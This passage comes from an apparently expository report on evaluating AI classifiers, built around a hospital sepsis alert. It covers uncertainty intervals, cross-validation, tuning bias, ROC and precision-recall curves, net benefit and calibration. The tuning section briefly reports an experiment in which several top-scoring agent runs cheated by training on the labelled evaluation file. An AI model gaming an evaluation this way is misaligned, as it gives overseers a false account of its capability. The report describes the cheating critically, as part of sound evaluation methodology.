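Whether that movement counts as error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

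The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but their uncertainty differs. If a model always gives the same answers to a fixed set of 200 questions, one run is enough to measure its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because another 200 questions might have been harder. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

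Keller and colleagues compare the simple average with two other methods. One runs each question several times and calculates the uncertainty separately for each kind of accuracy. The other uses a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on two things:

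ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The evaluator treats each question's easiness as a random draw from a normal distribution, estimates the spread of that distribution from the answers, and then uses the spread in calculating the uncertainty about performance on new questions.

Keller and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data and on the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows that all three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were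 for the models, so either different things are hard for models and people, or the labels are poor.

The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated tries at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The first task involves reading simple tables, and the models did consistently well on some questions and consistently badly on others. The second involves judging logical arguments, and the models were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. More questions would help with the first task, and more repeats with the second.

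The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve for easiness. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but not whether the questions represent a wider population, since nobody drew the GPQA questions at random from a list of all difficult science questions. The hospital is better placed because it can draw admissions at random from its own records.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the sampling error from the choice of questions cancels out. Even then, in his worked example, it takes about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference four times out of five.

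### Cross-validation

Data are often too scarce to set many cases aside for each design decision. Cross-validation lets developers use the same cases for both training and measurement, though never for both at once. Suppose the developers of the sepsis alert have 30,000 older admissions, separate from the 10,000 held-out ones. In five-fold cross-validation, they would:

1. divide the admissions into five parts, or folds, keeping each patient's records together;
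2. put the first fold aside and train a model on the other four;
3. measure the model's sensitivity on the fold they put aside;
4. repeat this with each of the other folds, training a new model from scratch each time;
5. average the five results.

Every admission is used for measurement once. With k folds, the procedure is called k-fold cross-validation, or leave-one-out when each fold is a single case.

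The average estimates how well a method of building models performs, because each of the five results comes from a different model. The developers usually choose the best settings and then train a final model on all 30,000 admissions, but cross-validation has not tested that final model. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) calls the extrapolation from the average to the final model "a rough approximation with no guarantee of faithfulness". The five results are also not independent, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their data. An analyst who treats them as independent will usually understate the uncertainty.

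Keeping each patient's records together prevents the leak described earlier. ISO/IEC give the example of software that seems to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers but is really recognising voices from its training data.

### Tuning and the best of many

Suppose developers try 20 versions of the alert on the same 700 cases, and every version has a true sensitivity of 78%. Each has the one-in-nine chance, mentioned earlier, of reaching 560 detections by luck. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches 560 is 1 − (8/9)²⁰, or about 90%. The best version will typically score around 81% on these cases, then fall back to about 78% on new patients. Versions of one model tend to miss the same patients, so the best score would be less inflated in practice. But developers may try hundreds of settings during tuning, and each one is another chance of a lucky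 score.

Picking the highest score can also favour cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on data use, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs, chose the best of the remaining attempts on the evaluation data, and scored it on a million flights that no agent had seen. The best of three attempts still beat a single attempt. Because they chose and scored on different data, luck in the choice did not inflate the score.

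Nested cross-validation follows the same principle when data are scarce. The developers set aside one outer fold and run a complete cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the settings. They train a model with those settings on all the remaining data and measure it once on the outer fold. Then they repeat this for the other outer folds. No case is used both to choose a model's settings and to score that model. The repetition adds computing time. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the developers train 505 models. The result still describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, so the finished model needs its own measurement on held-out data.

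Setting a threshold after seeing the test results is not always harmful. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, consider software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the threshold just above the highest age that the software assigns to any minor in the test, so none of them gets through. They caution that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the software look more reliable than it is. For this rule the worry seems overstated, provided that the 60 minors in their smallest test are a random sample. The threshold would let more than 5% of all minors through only if none of the 60 were among the 5% of minors with the highest age estimates, and the chance of that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This calculation holds only if the rule is fixed before the test, so it does not apply when a supplier can choose among several rules afterwards.

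If the hospital wants 95% confidence that all four reported limits hold at once, it can calculate each at 98.75% confidence, dividing the 5% risk by four. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests this method, called the Bonferroni correction, for software that has to meet several error limits. The hospital does not need the correction if it only wants to avoid passing a bad alert and insists that the alert meet all four requirements, because an alert that falls short on any one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it.

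### Two ways of stating the verdict

Frequentist statisticians treat the alert's sensitivity as a fixed, unknown number, so their 95% describes how reliable the method is. If evaluators repeated the whole study many times, the lower limit would be at or below the true sensitivity in at least 95% of the studies. People often misread this as a 95% chance that this particular alert's sensitivity is above 77.5%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) bases certification on such limits. An authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable, and a system passes only if the upper limit on its failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate.

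This approach needs random, independent cases and a sampling plan fixed in advance. If the evaluators check the result after every 100 cases and stop as soon as the alert passes, a bad alert has several chances to pass by luck, and the risk of wrongly passing it rises above 5%. Repeated checks after release cause the same problem.

Bayesian statisticians treat the sensitivity as uncertain. They assign a probability to each possible value before the evaluation (the prior) and update these probabilities with the results, which lets them answer the hospital's question directly. If every sensitivity from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, 560 detections in 700 cases give about a 48% probability that the alert meets the 80% requirement. The probability passes 95% at 578 detections, so the two approaches agree on the pass mark here.

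They can disagree when the prior contains more information. Suppose the supplier has an earlier trial in which the alert detected 170 of 200 cases, and the evaluators give it full weight. The probability rises from 48% to about 80%. The increase is reasonable if the earlier patients resembled the hospital's own, but misleading if the supplier picked its best trial. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the result depends only on the test data. Bayesian intervals don't depend on when the evaluators stop, but the cases must still represent the operating population, and the analysis must account correctly for any groups.

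Kaur adds the cost of a wrong decision. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as delaying a safe one, and that the evaluator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. Release is then justified if 915 independent prompts produce no detected harm. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000 prompts. The evaluators and the hospital should agree on these costs and the prior probabilities before anyone counts the detections.

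## Counting a classifier's errors: confusion matrices, ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The pass mark for the sepsis alert concerns only detections, and an alert that went off for every patient would reach it easily. Evaluators therefore have to count the false alarms too. A confusion matrix puts both kinds of mistake beside the correct results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
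| Sepsis | 560 (true positives) | 140 (false negatives) | 700 |
| No sepsis | 930 (false positives) | 8,370 (true negatives) | 9,300 |
| Total | 1,490 | 8,510 | 10,000 |

### Rates from the matrix

Evaluators calculate four common rates from these numbers:

- sensitivity, which machine-learning developers call recall: 560/700, or 80%;
- specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alert stays silent: 8,370/9,300, or 90%;
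- precision, the share of alerts that are right: 560/1,490, or 37.6%;
- accuracy, the share of all admissions that the alert gets right: 8,930/10,000, or 89.3%.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to mix up. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity is calculated among patients who have the outcome, which nobody knows when the alert goes off. A nurse who has just seen an alert needs the precision, which is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here about three in eight.

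A program that never alerts would be right about all 9,300 patients without sepsis, so its accuracy would be 93%, higher than the real alert's, even though it would detect no one. Accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed cases, so avoiding 930 false alarms outweighs missing another 560 patients. Even so, accuracy remains popular. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

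An evaluator can catch this kind of problem by working out what a useless program would score on the same measure. A program that always alerts scores 100% on sensitivity, and one that never alerts scores 100% on specificity, so neither measure is enough on its own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 85% for the alert and 50% for both useless programs.

Developers also like the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

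F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The alert's F1 score is 0.51. F1 leaves out the 8,370 true negatives, and its value depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. With "no sepsis" as the positive class, the same matrix gives an F1 of 0.94. Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures against two standards. The first is that a model should get its best expected score by stating the correct probabilities. The second is that a measure should either ignore the consequences of errors or account for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

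ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification on classification performance, covers error counts, for which the draft ISO/IEC specification on verification has no annex. ISO/IEC warn in TS 4213 that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Its headings cover F1, the two curves described below and tests of whether classifiers differ significantly, but none names a measure that weighs errors by their harm. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a replacement as a Draft International Standard on 29 May 2026. It would turn the technical specification into a full standard and extend it to regression (predicting a quantity), clustering (grouping similar cases) and recommendation. The draft is in its enquiry phase, when national standards bodies comment and vote, so the 2022 edition is still the published one.

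### When sepsis is rarer

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, which is 7% in the hospital's archive:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the hospital installs the same alert on wards where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. Among 10,000 admissions, 100 patients now develop sepsis. The alert detects 80 of them and raises 990 false alarms, so its precision is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%, even though its accuracy rises slightly to 89.9%. Staff would answer more than thirteen alerts for each case detected, and many would probably stop responding quickly.

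Evaluators can also create this problem through their choice of test sample. Sepsis cases are scarce, so a supplier may save effort by testing on 700 patients with sepsis and 700 without. The same alert would raise only 70 false alarms on this sample, for a precision of 89%. The sample is fine for estimating sensitivity and specificity if the evaluators choose patients at random within each group. But they have to put the real prevalence into the formula to estimate how often an alert will be right in practice.

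### Two curves for an open threshold

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's errors at one threshold, so it suits the final check of a system whose threshold is fixed. Developers who are still choosing between models or thresholds need to see how the errors change as the threshold moves.

For example, a model scores six patients for sepsis. The three with sepsis score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three without it score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The developers lower the threshold one score at a time and recount the model's errors at each step. The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert, or 1 minus the specificity.

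| Threshold | Sensitivity (recall) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. It starts at the bottom left corner, where nobody triggers an alert, and climbs to 1/3 when the threshold falls to 0.9. It then moves right by 1/3, climbs to 1, and runs along the top to the right-hand corner. The area under the curve consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 1/3, 1 and 1, so the total is 1/9 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/9.

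This area, the AUROC, is also the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The six patients form nine such pairs. The sepsis patient at 0.9 outranks all three patients without sepsis, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 outrank two each, so the AUROC is 7/9. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even if doctors then treated nobody because every risk looked tiny. Calibration analysis checks whether the stated probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the idea that a model becomes "useful" above some particular AUROC.

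If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the first model is better however false positives and false negatives are weighted. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the curve matters, and *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls ranking them by the area under the curve subjective.

The precision-recall curve plots precision, the last column of the table, against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. In this example, precision starts at 1, drops to 1/2, rises to 3/4 and falls again, so the curve is jagged. One common way to estimate the area under it, the AUPRC, is to average the precision at the score of each patient with sepsis, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 here, or about 0.81. Random scores give an area about equal to the prevalence. An area of 0.5 would therefore be about what chance gives for these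 six patients, half of whom have sepsis, but far better than chance on wards where 7% of patients develop it.

Points on a ROC curve can be joined with straight lines, because a hospital could reach any point on the line between two thresholds by applying one to some patients at random and the other to the rest. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* warns against joining points this way on a precision-recall curve. Suppose a stricter threshold gives the sepsis alert 280 detections and 70 false alarms, a precision of 80%. Using it for half the patients and the usual threshold for the other half would give about 420 detections and 500 false alarms, a precision of 46%, but a straight line between the two points would suggest 59%.

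### The dispute over rare events

Many guides recommend precision-recall curves when positive cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Each classifier's ROC curve looked the same on both datasets. At one point on its curve, a classifier that found 500 of the positives raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so the share of its positive answers that were right fell from about three quarters to about one quarter. This drop is visible on the precision-recall curve but not on the ROC curve.

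They then re-examined programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. In one set of 13,555 candidates from a worm, only 111 were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.89, but an AUPRC of only 0.05. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.77, but a higher AUPRC, 0.11. Biologists who could check only the top few candidates might therefore do better with MiRFinder.

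McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing between the two areas. They write both in the same form. Pick a positive case at random and set the threshold t at its score. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / alert rate(t)]

Here FPR is the false positive rate, and the alert rate is the share of all cases at or above the threshold. For the six patients, the false positive rates at the scores of the three positive patients are 0, 1/3 and 1/3. Their average is 2/9, so the first formula gives 7/9 again. The alert rates are 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, and the second formula gives 0.81, as before. Dividing by the alert rate gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few cases lie above the threshold.

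If the third sepsis patient in the example scored 0.25 instead of 0.4, the model would rank two adjacent pairs in the wrong order: a patient without sepsis at 0.8 above a sepsis patient at 0.7, and a patient without sepsis at 0.3 above the sepsis patient at 0.25. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 6/9 to 7/9. Swapping the upper pair raises the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.81. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general.

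The AUPRC therefore suits a drug company that will test only its few most promising molecules and loses money on each failure, but not screening, where the serious mistake is giving sick patients low scores. Predicting sepsis is more like screening, so the rarity of sepsis alone is a poor reason for the hospital to choose its model by AUPRC.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that selecting models by AUPRC could harm groups in which the condition is less common. Patients in these groups tend to have lower scores, so fixing mistakes among them raises the AUPRC less. In simulations of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting by AUPRC favoured the group with 5% prevalence, and in one version the ranking of patients in the other group got worse. The evidence from four real datasets is weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect grew as the difference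 in prevalence increased.

Their search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 claiming that the AUPRC is better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The usual citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which defends the precision-recall *curve* but not the area under it.

Separating the curves from the areas under them settles much of the dispute. An evaluator who knows the prevalence in a set of cases can convert either curve into the other almost completely, so the two hold nearly the same information. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that people overlook false alarms on a ROC plot, and a hospital planning its staffing should look at precision. But neither area gives the precision at the threshold the hospital will use. On which area to use for choosing a model, McDermott and colleagues have the better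 argument, because they show exactly how each area weights different improvements.

Practice in 2026 is still divided. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the older advice, while *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports the areas under both curves. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls for reporting the AUPRC alongside the AUROC. The models in its example predict from tissue images whether a tumour has high levels of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. Their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74, their AUPRC was 0.41 to 0.45 at a prevalence of about 21%, and at the default threshold they found only 7 or 8% of the positive cases. That last figure, which comes from a confusion matrix, is the most alarming, but a lower threshold might improve it a great deal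 without changing either area.

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* similarly criticises TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, two guidelines for reporting and appraising prediction models, for acknowledging the effects of class imbalance without explaining how to measure the shift in errors between classes as the threshold moves. An evaluator can show this shift by reporting the confusion matrix at three or four thresholds that the hospital might realistically use.

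### Weighing the two kinds of error

None of these measures takes account of how much worse it is to miss a case of sepsis than to send a nurse to a healthy patient. Net benefit does. It subtracts the false positives from the true positives after giving them a lower or higher weight:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and t is the lowest probability of sepsis at which a doctor would act. If the staff would accept up to nine false alarms for each real case, t is 10% and each false alarm cancels one ninth of a detection. The net benefit of the sepsis alert is then 0.056 − 0.093/9, or about 0.046. This is equivalent to finding 457 cases in 10,000 admissions with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the alert fires when a patient's stated probability reaches 10%.

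Evaluators compare the result with two simple policies. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone as a possible sepsis case gives 0.07 − 0.93/9, or −0.033, so the alert has a higher net benefit than either policy.

The doctors do not have to agree on exactly how many false alarms one detection is worth. The alert is better than no alert if a detection is worth more than about 1.7 false alarms (930/560), and better than treating everyone if a detection is worth fewer than about 60 (8,370/140). If the doctors' answers range from 5 to 40, the alert is better than both alternatives whichever answer the hospital uses. For other thresholds, evaluators draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the range of t that doctors consider reasonable.

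Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, on 894 patients, 434 of whom had cancer. Its AUROC was 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every patient the more extensive operation would have a net benefit of 0.43. Using ADNEX is still better, but by much less at this threshold than the AUROC might suggest, because surgeons who accept nine unnecessary operations for each cancer would operate on most of these patients anyway.

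The same reasoning casts doubt on the sepsis requirement. Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum sensitivities such as "at least 90% of cancers", because the threshold that achieves one may imply accepting almost any number of false alarms to detect one more case. The hospital can verify its 80% requirement as written, but it should be able to explain why it would reject an alert that found 78% of cases with half the false alarms. If detecting one case is worth nine false alarms, that alert would have a higher net benefit, about 0.049.

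The published version of the guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), treats four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. Flores and colleagues give the AUROC a smaller role. They think it suits decisions made under a quota of uncertain size, such as allocating intensive-care beds to the highest-ranked patients. When each decision is independent and the threshold is uncertain, they prefer to average the loss from errors over the plausible thresholds. The sepsis alert has no formal quota, but it may have one in practice on a night shift, when two nurses can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

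The choice of analysis therefore depends on what the hospital has already decided:

| Situation | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| The threshold is fixed | Confusion matrix, with precision at the expected prevalence |
| The threshold is open | ROC curve, or precision-recall curve if only the top of the ranking matters |
| Staff can act on a fixed number of cases | Precision or sensitivity among that many top-ranked cases |
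| The two errors differ in harm | Net benefit or expected cost |

### Groups inside the average

A single confusion matrix can combine groups for which the alert's sensitivity differs widely. Suppose 600 of the 700 sepsis cases were in patients admitted with an illness, and the alert detected 510 of them (85%). The other 100 were in patients recovering from surgery, and it detected 50 (50%). Overall, it detected 560 of 700, or 80%. Overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where half of the sepsis cases follow surgery, the same alert would detect only 67.5% of cases.

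A hundred cases are enough to reveal a failure this large, since the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Showing that the alert works in the smaller group is harder, because it would have to detect about 87 of the 100 surgical cases before the hospital could be 95% confident that its sensitivity there is at least 80%.

Van Calster and colleagues mention early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 positive cases for assessing a model, and judging a group separately takes that many within the group. Even this may be far too few for verification. By the earlier calculation, an alert with a true sensitivity of 83% needs about 1,050 cases to have a four-in-five chance of passing. Surgical patients make up one in seven of the sepsis cases, so the hospital would have to collect about 7,350 sepsis cases, from some 105,000 admissions, to get that many surgical ones. It can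 save a great deal of work by collecting extra surgical admissions, as long as it weights the groups by their real proportions when calculating the overall figures.

Curves are still unreliable when there are few cases. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random guesses 100 times at each of many class ratios and found that a lucky run could reach an AUROC of about 0.75. The curve for a group with a dozen sepsis cases may therefore look good or bad by chance.

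The hospital should name the groups in its requirement before the run. Otherwise a supplier can divide the patients by age or sex and never report the surgical cases separately.

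## Whether stated probabilities can be trusted: calibration analysis

The net benefit of the sepsis alert rested on an assumption, that the alert fires when a patient's stated probability of sepsis reaches 10%. That threshold suits doctors who would accept nine false alarms for each real case, but only if about one in ten of the patients given a 10% probability really develop sepsis. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system states and how often the predicted events happen. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

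P(event happens | stated probability = p) = p

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. Since 7% of the patients in the hospital's archive have sepsis, a program that gives every one of them a 7% probability of sepsis is perfectly calibrated, but it can't rank them, and its area under the ROC curve is 0.5. Squaring all the probabilities of a calibrated model that ranks patients well doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the model poorly calibrated. A probability of 10% becomes 1%, so patients with a stated risk of 1% develop sepsis ten times as often as the model predicts.

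### Measuring the gap

Exact probabilities seldom repeat, so evaluators sort similar ones into bins. Suppose the hospital tries the sepsis model on 1,000 intensive-care patients, among whom sepsis is common:

| Predictions | Mean stated probability | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each bin against the mean stated probability. Points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and here all three lie below it. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to tables weather forecasters were making by 1920. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, so evaluators should print the counts beside it.

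The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, conf(b) is the mean stated probability and acc(b) is the observed rate. For the intensive-care patients, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.08. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, 0.20.

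When a model chooses among many classes, the ECE of Guo and colleagues covers only the class with the highest probability. A doctor may also care about the second most likely diagnosis. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, therefore proposed two measures that cover all K classes. The static calibration error (SCE) uses bins of fixed width, and the adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses R ranges that each contain the same number of predictions:

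SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

ACE = (1/(K × R)) Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r,k) − conf(r,k)|

Both measures come to 0.08 in the example because "sepsis" and "no sepsis" have the same gaps, and ten ranges of 100 patients give the same average as the three bins, provided that the stated probabilities and observed rates are uniform within each bin. The measures differ in more complicated cases, and programs sometimes compute the same measure differently. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program for SCE pools the classes instead of averaging over them, so evaluators should report the formula along with the name.

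The ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation analysis lists all four abbreviations, but it defines a calibration measure as a ratio of confidence to accuracy, while all four measures use differences. This affects which bin looks worst, because the lowest bin has the smallest difference but the largest ratio (2, against about 1.3 for the other two). A perfect model has a ratio of 1 but a difference of 0, and the ratio is undefined in a bin where the event never happened. If a contract required a "calibration measure below 0.1", the draft's definition, taken literally, would require a model that understates every risk more than tenfold.

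"Overconfident" is another word to use carefully, because a model can overstate the risk of an event and still be underconfident in its answers. The intensive-care model overstates the risk of sepsis in every bin. But if all 900 patients in the two lower bins have stated probabilities below 0.5, its answer for each of them is "no sepsis", with an average confidence of 0.90 in the lowest bin and 0.60 in the middle one. Over all 1,000 patients, its average confidence in its answers is 80%, and 84% of the answers are right, so it is slightly underconfident in them.

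### Who needs the number

Calibration matters little if an alert fires only at one fixed threshold and evaluators have already counted its errors there. Rescaling the scores and the threshold to a range of 0 to 500 would leave the confusion matrix unchanged. Calibration analysis becomes necessary when a person or another program uses the probability itself.

In intensive care, a doctor who acts at a stated risk of 10% would often be treating patients whose real risk is about 5%. The doctor would then face nineteen false alarms for each real case, instead of the nine they had accepted. Other systems use the probability to decide when to defer to a person. If a hospital lets the software order antibiotics by itself when the stated probability is around 80% and sends all other patients to a doctor, it should expect 20 mistaken orders among the 100 patients with the highest stated probabilities,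 but it would get 40.

Errors also add up when someone combines predictions. The 1,000 stated probabilities sum to 260 cases of sepsis, but only 180 occur, so a manager who used them to plan staffing would prepare for 80 too many. Multiplying probabilities can make the error worse. If an agent must complete five independent steps and states a 90% chance of success for each, the implied chance of finishing the task is 59%. If the real chance is 80% per step, the chance of finishing is 33%.

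A low ECE may not protect any of these users. Suppose a model correctly gives 9,000 patients a 3% risk, and gives another 1,000 a 63% risk when only 43% of them develop sepsis. Its ECE is 0.02, because the 9,000 patients with accurate predictions dominate the average. The hospital would do better to set its acceptance criterion for the range where it makes decisions. It might require that, among patients with stated risks near 10%, the observed sepsis rate be within two percentage points of the mean stated risk, with 95% confidence. Checking this takes about 860 patients in that range, even if the two figures agree exactly.

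### How bins mislead

Opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose 100 patients have a stated risk of 62% and 80 of them develop sepsis, while another 100 have a stated risk of 68% and 50 develop it. A bin from 60 to 70% has a mean stated risk of 65% and an observed rate of 65%, so the gap is zero. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups, and each bin would have a gap of 18 percentage points.

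Narrower bins, however, contain fewer predictions, so chance alone can produce a gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If a perfectly calibrated model states probabilities near 50%, its ECE will average about 0.09 with 20 predictions per bin and about 0.009 with 2,000. The MCE is even more sensitive to chance, since the bin with the largest gap is often the one with the fewest predictions. Five predictions at 80% will show a gap of at least 0.20 unless exactly four of the events happen, so a perfectly calibrated model would show such a gap 59% of the time.

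Bins that each hold the same number of predictions help somewhat. Nixon and colleagues found that they gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods when the number of bins changed, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same advantage. However, overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can still cancel each other out.

The ECE has another fault, which would remain even with unlimited data and no bins: a tiny change in a model's predictions can change it greatly. Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% risk of sepsis, and half of them develop it, all with some visible sign that the other half lack. The ECE is zero. If the model now gives patients with the sign 51% and the others 49%, its predictions become slightly more useful, but the ECE jumps to 0.49, because everyone in the first group develops sepsis and nobody in the second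 does.

Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid such jumps by smoothing. To estimate the gap near a stated risk of 30%, they average the difference between outcome and prediction over all patients, giving the most weight to those whose stated risks are closest to 30%. They then average the size of these gaps over the whole range of stated risks. An algorithm sets the amount of smoothing, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a bin width. A smooth error of 0.05 means that changing the model's predictions by about 0.05 on average could make it perfectly calibrated. For one model they plot, the error is 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing, plus or minus 0.016.

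The smooth error is harder to interpret than simpler calibration measures because its definition is more complicated, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Its name can also cause confusion, because *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses "smooth calibration error" for an older and different measure. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that a program that gives everyone the base rate still gets an excellent score. This is correct for a calibration measure, but it means a report needs other measures too.

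### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

If the true probability of sepsis is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, and a score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), is also proper. It penalises misplaced certainty far more heavily, and becomes infinite if the model gave a probability of zero to even one event that happened.

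The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the observed rates in the bins differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. The intensive-care model has a calibration error of 0.0085, a resolution of 0.0321 and an uncertainty of 0.1476. If all predictions within each bin are equal, its Brier score is 0.0085 − 0.0321 + 0.1476 = 0.124. A model that gives every patient the base rate of 18% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.148. The intensive-care model therefore forecasts better despite being miscalibrated, and perfect recalibration would improve its score to about 0.116.

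Nixon and colleagues object that a proper scoring rule does not measure calibration directly. They are right that a single Brier score does not show whether a model ranks badly or states the wrong probabilities, but splitting the score into its three parts does. Similarly, *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve together because a model may be well calibrated on average and still give its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

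### Probabilities for written answers

The sepsis model gives one probability per patient, but a language model produces a sequence of tokens, so evaluators first have to decide what to treat as the probability of its answer.

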